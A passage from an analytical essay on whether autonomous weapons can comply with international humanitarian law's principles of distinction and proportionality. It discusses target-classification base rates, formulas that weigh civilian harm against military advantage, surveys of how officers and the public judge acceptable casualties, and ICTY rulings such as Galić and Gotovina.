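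The classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 inhabitants, but almost three-quarters of the people it flags are civilians. If half the inhabitants were fighters, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters. Anyone who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would get that 95 per cent and could easily expect it to hold in the town.

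Checking each flagged person with a second sensor can help a great deal. If the second sensor is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will confirm about 18 of the fighters and only two or three of the civilians, which raises the probability that a confirmed person is a fighter to 88 per cent. This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. If 49 people were flagged because they were carrying long-handled tools, a second camera may well make the same mistakes.

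Published accuracy figures also need careful reading. Trabucco and Heller cite a security system called PatScan, which they say can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with "nearly 95 percent accuracy". The figure appears to be the software's confidence in a single detection, not its success rate over many people. Detecting weapons at a doorway also doesn't show that a system can identify fighters in a town where civilians are armed too.

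### How much doubt is too much?

An attacker who knows the probability still has to decide whether it is high enough. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) presume civilian status in case of doubt, but the treaty does not define doubt. Vestner thinks armed forces can easily express doubt as a probability, such as a threshold of 80 per cent certainty that the target is lawful.

Choosing this threshold means weighing two errors, as it did for the submarine hunter's cutoff. If wrongly attacking a civilian does harm *C* and sparing a lawful target does harm *M*, then by the same calculation attacking is the better choice only when the probability of a lawful target exceeds *C* / (*C* + *M*). A threshold of 80 per cent therefore implies that wrongly attacking a civilian is four times as bad as sparing a fighter. The table shows what other thresholds imply. The last column is for the invented town and assumes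 that the classifier still flags 19 of the 20 fighters.

| Threshold | Cost of attacking a civilian, relative to sparing a fighter | Highest rate of wrongly flagged civilians at which flagged people reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 in 52 |
| 80% | 4 times | 1 in 206 |
| 95% | 19 times | 1 in 980 |
| 99% | 99 times | About 1 in 5,100 |

The classifier in the example wrongly flagged one civilian in 20, so it would fail at all of these thresholds. Engineers can calculate the last column, but not which row is right.

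The presumption of civilian status probably does not correspond to any row. Vestner argues that the threshold must be at least 50 per cent, because otherwise the attacker would be more uncertain than certain. But at exactly 50 per cent, the presumption would do little more than settle cases where the evidence was evenly balanced, and an attacker could shoot anyone who was slightly more likely than not to be a fighter. If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, an attacker who relied on evidence could hardly ever attack. The right threshold presumably lies in between, but Vestner finds no clear guidance in the treaty or customary law on where.

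The formula can also permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which the treaty's wording does not obviously allow. Suppose an armed force uses the 80 per cent threshold for ordinary fighters and considers it ten times as bad to spare a senior commander as to spare an ordinary fighter. The threshold for attacking someone who might be the commander then falls to 4 / (4 + 10), or about 29 per cent. Vestner's floor of 50 per cent would prevent this, but it does not follow from the formula. He does allow thresholds to vary with the target and the situation. Article 50(1) does not mention how valuable the target would be if the attacker's suspicion were correct.

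The formula also omits a third option, to keep watching. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a machine's confidence is 85 per cent after one glimpse and another minute of observation would settle the question, passing an 80 per cent threshold does not show that the attacker has done everything feasible. Designers could add the value of further observation to the calculation, but they would then have to decide how much delay and risk to their own side to accept for a clearer picture.

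An armed force could still adopt a high threshold as a safeguard and require its machines to hold fire below it. Commanders could test and enforce this threshold. But it would be a policy for applying the presumption, and a reasonable commander might still doubt a target that passed it.

### Is the problem the weapon or its use?

Winter concluded that using autonomous weapons based on the technology of 2020 would be unlawful, because distinction requires judgement based on an awareness of the situation. Deciding whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities, or whether a wounded fighter can still fight, does seem to require such judgement, at least in some cases. Recognising a tank in open desert seems to require much less, so the argument is stronger against some uses than against all of them. It also depends on how well machines could judge situations in 2020, and would have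 to be made again for later systems.

Trabucco and Heller object that the debate rarely asks how well human soldiers do. They describe an attack in Afghanistan on women who were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where American forces had come under fire before. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four others aged between six and seventeen.

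Such errors have known causes. Lack of sleep, stress and multitasking make soldiers worse at identifying targets, and gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one series of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns. During the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles of two main types that American forces lost.

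Trabucco and Heller infer that machines might eventually outperform soldiers in at least some situations. They call their own comparison impressionistic and want researchers to test people and machines on the same tasks. Heller has also argued more generally against ruling out machines for lacking human understanding. Machines do not get tired or frightened. But the claim that they would not see enemies merely because they expected to find them needs qualifying, because software trained on too high a proportion of fighters can overestimate how many there are in a town. Evidence that soldiers make many mistakes does not show that a particular machine makes fewer.

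Wood thinks the critics misunderstand what distinction regulates. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, and the law doesn't require it to. Commanders must direct their attacks at lawful targets, use weapons they can direct at those targets, and choose suitable weapons for each mission. A weapon's limitations therefore restrict where people may use it, without making it unlawful everywhere.

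Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work there, and he assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that using the drone could be obligatory because it would kill fewer people.

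One objection is that the bomb kills civilians who happen to be near the target, whereas the drone singles them out. Wood replies that the drone cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because it is not an agent. The person who sent it was attacking the command centre, and would have known with either weapon that civilians were likely to die. Wood acknowledges that some scholars consider even the bomb a breach of distinction in these circumstances.

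His reply is persuasive for the command centre because people have already identified the building as a lawful target. It is less persuasive if they send the same drone into the invented town to look for fighters. Nobody has chosen a building or a person in that case, and the 49 civilians whom the software flags would be the targets of an attack rather than bystanders.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines how much people have decided before the machine acts. Sari uses NATO doctrine to show that target selection has many stages. Political leaders define which sets of targets the armed forces may consider. Staff then identify candidates, check the intelligence, review whether each target is lawful and rank those that remain. Just before an attack, the forces carrying it out must confirm that the object or person in front of them is the approved target. An autonomous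 weapon typically does only some of the last steps, comparing what its sensors detect with a profile people have given it.

Sari reports that automated weapons have so far mostly engaged targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, though he expects this to change. Software already helps with the earlier stages of targeting in more complicated settings. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks whether the phone with a flagged number is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. This criterion is measurable, but a match shows only where the phone is, so the analyst still needs other evidence that its owner is a fighter.

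The stages matter legally because of the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and identifying the individual person or object. He argues that the duty applies to the actual target, so operators cannot fully fulfil it when they launch a weapon to search for members of a category. He reads the ICRC as suggesting that they must fulfil it by then. For enemy tanks, people can settle the legal classification in advance and leave the weapon to find one. For civilians who may be taking part in the fighting, the classification depends on what each person is doing at the time, so operators can complete much less of the verification before launch. Sari also holds that the proportionality assessment must follow verification, so operators cannot complete it at launch either.

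## Can proportionality be calculated?

An attacker who has verified a target still has to decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, follows other writers in dividing this decision into three steps: forecasting the civilian harm, forecasting the military advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Zając is a philosopher writing about ethics, but he starts from the treaty's wording. A machine that is good at one step may be no use for the others. Zając points out that different people can take different steps, and that software could forecast the civilian harm and leave the weighing to a commander.

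### Forecasting the harm

Armed forces call the first step collateral damage estimation. Planners predict the incidental harm a particular weapon would cause if used against a particular target at a particular place and time. For instance, they may want to know whether a 2,000-pound bomb that hit a bridge would make the block of flats next to it collapse. Commanders already use software for this, though many of the details are secret. Zając describes the software's work as "physics, not ethics", and notes that even writers sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that machines can do the basic version of this work.

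In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the number of people near the target by the probability that the weapon would kill each of them. With twenty people in the flats and a 30 per cent chance of death for each, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.3 = 6. A physical model of the blast can give the 30 per cent, but the number of people has to come from surveillance or other intelligence. If forty people are at home, the forecast should have been 12, however accurate the blast model is.

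Planners also have to decide how far to trace the consequences of an attack. The strike on the bridge might damage a power station and leave a city without electricity for days. Some people would then die of treatable conditions because they could not charge their phones to call an ambulance. Lawyers disagree about whether attackers must count these "reverberating effects", but Zając thinks it would be morally callous to ignore them. He suggests giving the machine a database of essential infrastructure, with restrictions on attacking anything near it. This might protect civilians well, but the staff would be deciding in advance how much of that risk the machine may take, without estimating how many people the power cut would kill.

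Different kinds of harm are also hard to add up. Software can list six deaths, fifteen injuries and a ruined library, but someone has to decide how much each counts before the software can combine them into one figure. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) note that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. They find it much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside.

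*Collateral kids* raises a similar question about an enemy leader in a house with other people, six of whom turn out to be young children at a birthday party. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso would give children's lives more weight. Zając would not, because he fears that ranking civilians would make some seem acceptable targets. Whichever view is right, someone has to decide how much weight to give each life before comparing the harm with the military advantage.

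### Forecasting the advantage

According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, military advantage can consist only in gaining ground and in destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces. Analysts can measure territory and count tanks, but the value of either depends on what the commander is trying to do. Zając gives the example of a single tank that blocks a road. Destroying it matters a great deal if the commander plans to use the road as the main route of an offensive, and much less if the commander has chosen another route.

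Dinstein concludes that the attacking commander's own state of mind should determine the value of such gains. Zając accepts that the value depends on the commander's plan, but he would apply the reasonable commander standard here too. Commanders can overvalue a useless position or an obsolete weapon, and they tend to overestimate what the attacks they favour will achieve.

Forecasts of advantage are also hard to check. The advantage of an attack is the difference between how the war goes with it and how it would have gone without it, and only one of these happens. Engineers can improve a model of blast damage by comparing its predictions with actual damage, but they cannot rerun a battle without the strike. Zając observes that commanders can usually give at least a broad estimate of how many people an attack will kill, but can seldom estimate how many it will save. Outsiders have even less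 information. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that the benefits often depend on how the attacker interpreted the situation at the time, which makes them hard for others to identify or quantify afterwards.

The task is simpler lower down the hierarchy. A tank commander who destroys an enemy tank because it might otherwise kill her crew has little idea how its loss affects the campaign, and nobody expects her to know. Zając thinks the advantage at this level consists mostly of enemy losses and ground gained, which people can count.

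### A formula for the comparison

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, researchers in Amsterdam and The Hague, have turned the whole comparison into a formula. They set out its structure in 2022 in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* and published a more detailed version the following year.

Their hypothetical system first lists the available decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It discards any aimed at unlawful targets. The authors assume software can do this, but acknowledge that recognising direct participation in hostilities would be difficult. For each remaining decision, the system predicts the possible results and their probabilities.

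It then scores every result on two main "values", military advantage and the well-being of civilians. Each of these can combine more specific values, such as ground gained or disruption to the enemy's activities. Because the results are uncertain, the system multiplies each result's score by its probability and adds up the products:

expected score of a decision = Σ (probability of the result × score of the result).

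Let IH be the expected score for incidental harm and MA the expected score for military advantage. Under the rule in the 2022 paper, an attack is legal if

IH / MA ≤ *p*.

Here *p* is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage, not a probability. Another test requires the system to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The system also rejects decisions that break a weapons treaty or fall short of minimum scores the commander has set as goals. It ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage. If none remain, no lawful attack would achieve the commander's goals.

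A further test, meant to minimise harm, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Given one option with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another with a harm of 10 and an advantage of 100, the test selects the second, although it does five times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues reason that commanders may reject a less harmful option if it would mean giving up too much military advantage. That is a defensible reading of the duty to take feasible precautions, but a ratio is only one way to weigh harm against advantage, and it can favour the attacker.

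People supply the scores in one of two ways. Experts can write a formula that calculates them from the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings and the properties of the weapon. Or annotators can score sample results, and engineers can train software to predict how the annotators would score new ones. Neither paper says who should choose *p*, or how.

Kwik and colleagues call their aim "explorative". They want to show that the task is possible from a programming perspective, and make no claim about whether anyone could build the system in practice. They would use neural networks to produce the scores but keep the legal tests explicit, so that a reviewer could see which test an attack had failed, though perhaps not why a network had scored the harm as it did. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental check of a formal model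 of this kind. Experiments can establish whether software applies its tests as designed, but not whether *p* has the right value.

Zurek and colleagues consider the scoring, rather than the balancing, the main technical and moral challenge. Taylor Woodcock has expressed stronger doubts. She worked with Zurek and others on a weighting model for military decision-support software, which they presented in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022). Nearly two years later, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), she concluded that such systems currently cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires.

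### Six deaths and thirty points

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the scores. Planners expect an attack on a fuel depot to kill six civilians, and they score its military advantage at 30. They set *p* at 1, so the harm may not exceed the advantage. If they count each death as 4 points, the harm is 24 and the attack passes. If they count each death as 6 points, the harm is 36 and the attack fails, although the depot, the bomb and the forecast are the same.

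The planners could also have changed the result by changing *p*. If each death counts for *w* points and they expect *n* deaths, the attack passes when

*n* ≤ (*p* / *w*) × MA.

Only the ratio of *p* to *w* affects which attacks an armed force approves. A force that counted a death as 6 points and set *p* at 1.5 would approve the same attacks as one that counted a death as 4 points and set *p* at 1. An inspector who saw the first force's weights without its value of *p* might wrongly think it stricter. Both forces require at least 4 points of military advantage for each expected death. Someone also has to decide what earns a point of advantage, so an inspector would learn little from even that figure alone.

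The six deaths could instead be an average. Suppose twelve people work at the depot, and the planners think it equally likely that all of them are there or that all have gone home. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the formula gives the same results as before. At 4 points a death, the attack passes despite an even chance that the harm will be 48 points, although it would fail if the planners were certain of that harm.

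Killing twelve people may be more than twice as bad as killing six, which the average does not show. If annotators scored twelve deaths at 70 instead of 48, the expected harm would be 35 and the attack would fail the proportionality test. Zurek and colleagues do not require the score to rise in proportion to the number of deaths, so their model can allow for this, but someone has to decide how steeply the score rises.

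It also does not show that the planners could find out more. They could watch the gate and attack only if the workers had left. Even if they lost the opportunity half the time by waiting, the expected advantage would fall only to 15, while the expected deaths would fall to zero. The model's minimisation test would favour this option, but only if someone had included waiting in the list of decisions.

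Rare disasters raise a related problem. Zurek and colleagues consider only results that have a "reasonable chance" of occurring, which they represent as a minimum probability. If there were a 1 per cent chance that burning fuel would spread to a nearby district and kill 600 people, that would add six deaths to the average. A minimum probability of 2 per cent would exclude those deaths from the calculation.

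The treaty doesn't settle how attackers should handle uncertainty about harm. It refers to harm that "may be expected", which need not mean a statistical average. Zurek and colleagues report that commentators want commanders to consider uncertainty, though not in every detail. Their own proposal is to use averages.

### Is there a common unit?

Many critics think nobody can assign these points in a principled way, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. In *Applying IHL Targeting Rules to Practical Situations*, Fenrick (2009) found no general agreement on the relative values of civilian losses and military advantage, and hoped lawyers and officers would clarify them by discussing case studies.

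Occasionally the military advantage consists of lives saved, so it can be measured in the same units as the civilian deaths. Zając describes an American captain in Afghanistan who was under fire and had two wounded men. After trying other ways of forcing out the people in a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation should trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, this ratio would allow the captain's decision, but not if two mothers and four children had been in the building. Hurka's ratio is a moral claim that others might reject, though, and he doesn't think it is precise enough to condemn killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers.

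One reply to the critics is that commanders compare lives with military advantage anyway. Like Schuller, Zając thinks people agree about the extremes: killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is almost always excessive, and killing one civilian usually is not. If nobody could make even these judgements, human commanders could not apply the rule either. Anyone who accepts both judgements has put rough limits on what a tank is worth in civilian lives. The lack of a common unit therefore doesn't rule out a formula, but people have to set the exchange rate because it can't be measured.

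A more damaging objection is that a formula with a single cutoff always draws a sharp line, and "excessive" does not seem to have one. Zając remarks that we would think someone insane if they claimed that making seven families homeless to save one life was acceptable but making eight homeless was not. Competent commanders could be unsure whether six deaths at the depot would be excessive, and still be unsure if the forecast fell to five.

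Designers could respond by using a range of weights. If reasonable people would count a death as anything from 4 to 6 points, the results for the depot are as follows.

| Expected deaths | Harm at 4 points each | Harm at 6 points each | Result against an advantage of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 30 | Passes at every weight |
| 6 | 24 | 36 | Depends on the weight |
| 7 | 28 | 42 | Depends on the weight |
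| 8 | 32 | 48 | Fails at every weight |

The software could then decide the clear cases and refer the others to a person. The objection from precision defeats a formula with one exact cutoff, at least as an account of what "excessive" means, but it largely fails against a formula with a range. The ends of the range are still more exact than anyone's judgement, although designers could widen the range to be safe. They might base it on experiments in which officers judge the same attacks, if they thought typical officers were reasonable.

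If no person is available, the machine needs a default for the cases in the middle, and people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about what it should be. Zając quotes the military law scholar Gary Solis, who says that close cases are not violations. On that view, the machine could attack when it expects six deaths. The legal philosopher Adil Haque thinks soldiers should not harm civilians unless the attack is clearly proportionate, so on his view the machine would have to hold fire.

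To avoid numbers, the legal scholar J. D. Wright proposed classifying both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive. Where the two are equal, he considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in counterinsurgency. These categories may help commanders structure their thinking, but as Zając points out, they have to argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

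### Is proportionality a utilitarian test?

Winter, who later doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the principle of distinction, argued in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018) that proportionality is fundamentally a utilitarian concept, because it requires the gain from an attack to outweigh the harm. To calculate it, he recommended starting from the work of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who proposed judging actions by the pleasure and pain they cause, taking account of factors such as intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Officials, officers and programmers would adapt Bentham's methods to the gains and harms of war. Winter hoped that states would take the opportunity to hold machines to a stricter standard than the law requires.

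*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* also describes a resemblance, arguing that legal thinking about proportionality and AI decision support both build on cost-benefit analysis. But Winter's version of the test differs from the treaty's. When each death counts for 6 points, the harm at the depot is 36 and the advantage 30, so a utilitarian who accepted those scores would reject the attack. The treaty forbids *excessive* harm, and on the permissive reading that Zając reports, an attack is unlawful only if the harm significantly outweighs the advantage.

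The two approaches also count different things. Bentham would have counted the suffering of enemy soldiers, but the proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. He would have counted benefits to everyone, whereas military advantage benefits one side and usually harms the other, so it does not measure the general good. Bentham's approach also presupposes a common scale, which the critics say does not exist. Comparing the rule with utilitarianism may help designers list harms and allow for their probability, but it cannot establish how many civilian deaths would be proportionate to capturing a hill.

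### Limits set in advance

Zając doubts that any machine without human-level understanding could judge whether harm is excessive. He therefore asks whether people could make that judgement before the machine attacks, and offers three solutions.

The first is to use autonomous weapons only where they would cause no more than negligible harm to civilians. Zając thinks this would allow attacks on most targets at sea, almost all in the air, and some in deserts, jungles and polar regions. People would still have to decide what is negligible. He considers felling one tree in a dense forest negligible, but not making a building uninhabitable.

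In the second solution, a commander sets a limit on civilian harm for a specific target, and the machine holds fire if its estimate just before the attack exceeds that limit. Zając draws here on the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher. US forces have used a similar figure, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adopts as a threshold for testing language models.

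Zając argues that this would be much like giving a limit to a human pilot, except that the machine would have no desire for the strike to go ahead and so no motive to lower its estimate. He would have the commander's judgement expire, usually within hours or a day. A railway line will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but a building that is key to the enemy's defences can lose that importance within an hour.

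His third solution extends this to whole classes of target, as the earlier ceiling of five deaths did for command posts. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a typical tank or supply truck in a particular sector, and autonomous weapons would search for targets within that limit. Zając calls this a "price tag". He compares it to the formulas that doctors and ethicists wrote for distributing COVID vaccines, a decision few people would have wanted to leave to a local doctor's intuition. The comparison supports setting priorities in advance, but the vaccine formulas distributed a benefit among people the planners were trying to help, while one side sets a price tag for the deaths of people who may belong to the other.

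Zając discusses three critics of such limits. Wagner wrote in 2014 that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment would be worth. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war, but not if it means a few hours before the attack, since artillery and torpedoes also take time to reach their targets. Louise Doswald-Beck, a specialist in international humanitarian law, objected that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając accepts this for an exact figure such as 241, but thinks people can still agree that some numbers are clearly too high and others clearly acceptable. Amoroso worries that such limits would trivialise the assessment by making it merely quantitative.

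Wagner's point does count against using a fixed score for military advantage. Maathuis (2026) similarly criticizes existing software, which often treats proportionality as a "static threshold or linear trade-off" although circumstances change. Regular updates can reduce this problem but not remove it, since a machine may be acting alone because nobody can communicate with it.

Zając also argues that price tags would make machines cautious. A tank may be especially valuable because of where it is, but the machine would count only the value that any tank has. The argument holds only if every tank the machine attacks has at least that value. An abandoned tank may have almost none, and a machine that failed to recognise it could kill civilians for almost no military advantage. Zając accepts that commanders would have to allow for such mistakes. If one in five tanks in a sector were a worthless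 wreck that the machine could not distinguish from the rest, the average advantage of an attack would be a fifth lower. A limit of five deaths should then fall to four, by the same reasoning used to set the original limit.

The critics' other objections leave open who should choose the limits. In a 2014 passage that Zając quotes, Sassòli suggested a possible benefit of autonomous weapons, which is that they might oblige states to agree "on how exactly proportionality must be calculated" and on which factors affect it. The exchange rate would still be a choice rather than a measured fact, but states would make it together instead of leaving it to a contractor or one army's staff. States could also check one another's systems against the same criteria. However, they may be reluctant to publish a number of acceptable deaths, and an enemy who knew the number could keep that many civilians near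 each tank.

Even an agreed formula could use only the factors its designers had thought of. If the workers at the depot have gone home, the planners may expect no deaths, and the attack will pass whatever weight the formula gives to deaths. An officer may then learn from a radio message that the depot's fuel runs the pumps supplying water to a camp of displaced people. A reasonable commander would take this into account, because the legal test covers whatever relevant information the attacker has. If the formula has no entry for the pumps, its score will stay the same. The designers could add water supplies to the list, but they could not be sure that it would include the next important fact. A formula therefore cannot replace the legal test, whatever its weights, although commanders could still use one to set an upper limit on the harm a machine may cause.

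## How consistently do people apply these standards?

Heller would judge a machine's compliance with the law against that of human soldiers. For recognising tanks, testers can make this comparison by counting the errors that machines and soldiers make. They can't count wrong verdicts on proportionality in the same way, because to count how often commanders approve excessive attacks, they would first have to know which attacks were excessive.

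Statistics from real wars are little help in measuring how consistently people apply these standards. Commentators often use the ratio of civilians to fighters killed in a whole campaign as a sign of how lawfully an army fought. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) objects that the law requires a separate assessment of each attack. An army that carried out hundreds of attacks that endangered no civilians and one that was plainly excessive could still have a low ratio.

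Researchers can describe the same imaginary attack to many people and compare their verdicts. This shows whether people agree, which is easier to find out than whether they are right.

### Officers, scholars and the public

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiment of this kind. The participants were 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

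The researchers assessed the verdicts for convergence (whether experts reached similar verdicts), sensitivity (whether verdicts responded to relevant factors) and robustness (whether people resisted biases). The academics and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the lay people, and they understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group converged to a reasonable degree. De Wijze and colleagues concluded that proportionality may not protect civilians reliably even when both sides in a war try to comply with it.

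People can understand a principle, respond to the right factors and still disagree a lot. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, attributes this disagreement to the exchange rate between military value and civilian deaths, *k*. Nobody can say what *k* should be, and he had hoped the experts would supply it.

In an invented example, ten officers consider an attack on the same enemy headquarters, and each names the most civilian deaths he or she would accept. Their answers are 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 60. They then learn that the headquarters is twice as valuable as they had thought, and each doubles the figure. All ten have responded sensibly to a relevant fact, but the most permissive officer still accepts thirty times as many deaths as the strictest, because each officer's own *k* has not changed.

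In the real experiment, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans in how far they agreed, among both academics and officers.

Two written scenarios and officers from two countries are a narrow basis for conclusions about all commanders. Real commanders also have staff and legal advisers, and discussion with them might bring verdicts closer together. But the gap between the Israeli and American officers suggests that verdicts could converge within each army and still differ between armies. An army can also make its officers consistent by giving them a number to apply, but that consistency would show only that they follow orders.

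### Why people disagree

People may reach different verdicts because they assumed different facts, hold different values, or judge inconsistently, and of these only inconsistency is simply an error.

A short scenario leaves readers to fill in many details. One officer may imagine that the enemy would replace the headquarters within a day, and another that its loss would end an offensive. They would then be judging different attacks, and a fuller description might bring their judgments closer. The same problem arises with real attacks. Townley quotes Fenrick's prediction that military participants and outside reviewers would develop two versions of the law, because the reviewers would lack access to the relevant facts.

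Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, changed one such fact. In five experiments with 2,204 participants, they asked whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few people endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but over twice as many did when the bystander's identity was unknown. Some participants may have assumed that the unknown bystander was probably an enemy, although the legal presumption of civilian status does not let a pilot assume this.

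Participants in these experiments were also more likely to endorse the bombing if they favoured "total war", the theory that armies should not distinguish between military and civilian targets. British participants endorsed it less often than Americans did, which Danielson and colleagues attribute to different attitudes to total war. Even when people's judgements differ because a fact is missing, their values may affect what they assume about it.

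Military experience may affect both what people foresee and how they weigh it. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which participants took the role of a commander deciding whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into a military camp. Civilian participants divided about evenly, while about 80 per cent of military participants refused entry. The military participants tended to justify such choices by their longer-term consequences for the deployment. They may have foreseen dangers that the civilians overlooked, or they may have cared more about the mission, and the percentages don't distinguish between these explanations. The dilemma also doesn't test proportionality, since the commander isn't attacking anyone.

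*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that values matter. Its six studies involved thousands of Israelis and Americans (Petrova, 2026, *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*). In most of the studies, a country fighting in self-defence prepares to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. Participants gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. The researchers also asked how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable, which helps to separate moral views from assumptions about the facts.

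Participants on the political right consistently gave much higher limits than those on the left, whether the enemy was a real rival, a strategic partner or an invented country, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. The strongest explanation was that people on the left put more weight on fairness and on protecting individuals from harm. In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their political group either opposed or largely accepted civilian casualties. According to Petrova, this changed what participants believed about their group but not the limits they gave.

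These participants were members of the public, so officers may not disagree in the same way. But the results suggest that even people with the same facts would disagree about the weights that any formula for proportionality needs.

Inconsistency is different because it can occur within one person, who may reach different verdicts on the same facts on different days or let an irrelevant detail affect the answer. For example, an investigator may condemn a decision because it turned out badly, although hindsight is not supposed to count (Broude and Levy, 2019). Researchers can test for this error by giving people the same decision with different outcomes.

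People can reach widely different verdicts even when each of them is consistent. In the invented example, each officer applies the same *k* before and after learning the headquarters' true value. Research suggests that real people can be consistent too. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* studies a war dilemma in which saving soldiers leads to civilian deaths. Its versions differ in whether the civilians supported the war and whether the soldiers volunteered. As the title indicates, the researchers think people can balance conflicting values coherently, though different people may balance them differently.

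Some sets of values may still be unacceptable in law. The officer who would accept 60 deaths may be accepting more than any reasonable commander would. But the survey can't establish this, because the officer whose answer is furthest from the others isn't necessarily wrong.

### Reasonableness in court

Judges have to reach a verdict even when experts disagree. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the ICTY asked what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected. Galić had commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, and the charges included sniping at and shelling civilians there.

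The judges also applied a reasonable-person standard when there was doubt about whether a victim was a civilian. According to the ICTY's summary, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. This gives the accused some room for error, because the prosecution fails to prove its case if some reasonable people would have taken the victim for a combatant, even if others would not.

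The wording on proportionality is less favorable to the accused. The test is whether a reasonable person "could have expected excessive civilian casualties". In the invented example, six of the ten officers would consider 15 deaths excessive. If all ten are reasonable, then a reasonable person could have expected excessive casualties, even though four officers would have approved the attack. Read literally, the test seems to make the stricter officers' view decisive. If a judge instead asked whether any reasonable commander could have approved the attack, the more permissive officers' view would be decisive.

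The judges in *Galić*, an ICTY case, did not have to settle many such cases. They held that some apparently disproportionate attacks can support an inference that the attacker was targeting civilians. That inference is stronger when the disproportion is greater, so it is most useful where reasonable people would agree anyway. A separate opinion emphasised how difficult it was for a commander to avoid civilian casualties in a city where the opposing army had a sizeable presence.

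Courts had made allowances for a commander's position before. Townley mentions the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose forces used scorched-earth tactics. The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him on that charge because, in his position, he could have concluded that the circumstances permitted such tactics, so the judges did not have to decide whether he was right.

### The 200-metre standard

The trial judges in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina tried to use a measurable criterion. In August 1995 his forces had shelled Knin and three other towns in the Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia. The judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or shelled the towns indiscriminately.

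Nobody could observe the gunners' aim, so the judges measured where the shells had landed. They treated a shell as aimed at a target they considered legitimate if it fell within 200 metres of it, and as evidence of an unlawful attack if it fell further away. Townley notes that 4.5 per cent of the attacks were unlawful by this measure.

The ICTY appeal judgment sets out the evidence the trial judges had on the guns' accuracy. Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said the range could vary by up to 55 metres because of the gun and shell themselves, plus 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind or air temperature. Marko Rajčić, the Croatian army's artillery chief for the area, put the error in distance at 70 to 75 metres for one type of gun. Andrew Leslie, an officer with extensive artillery experience who had served with the UN in Knin, considered a first shot acceptable if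 it landed within 400 metres of its target.

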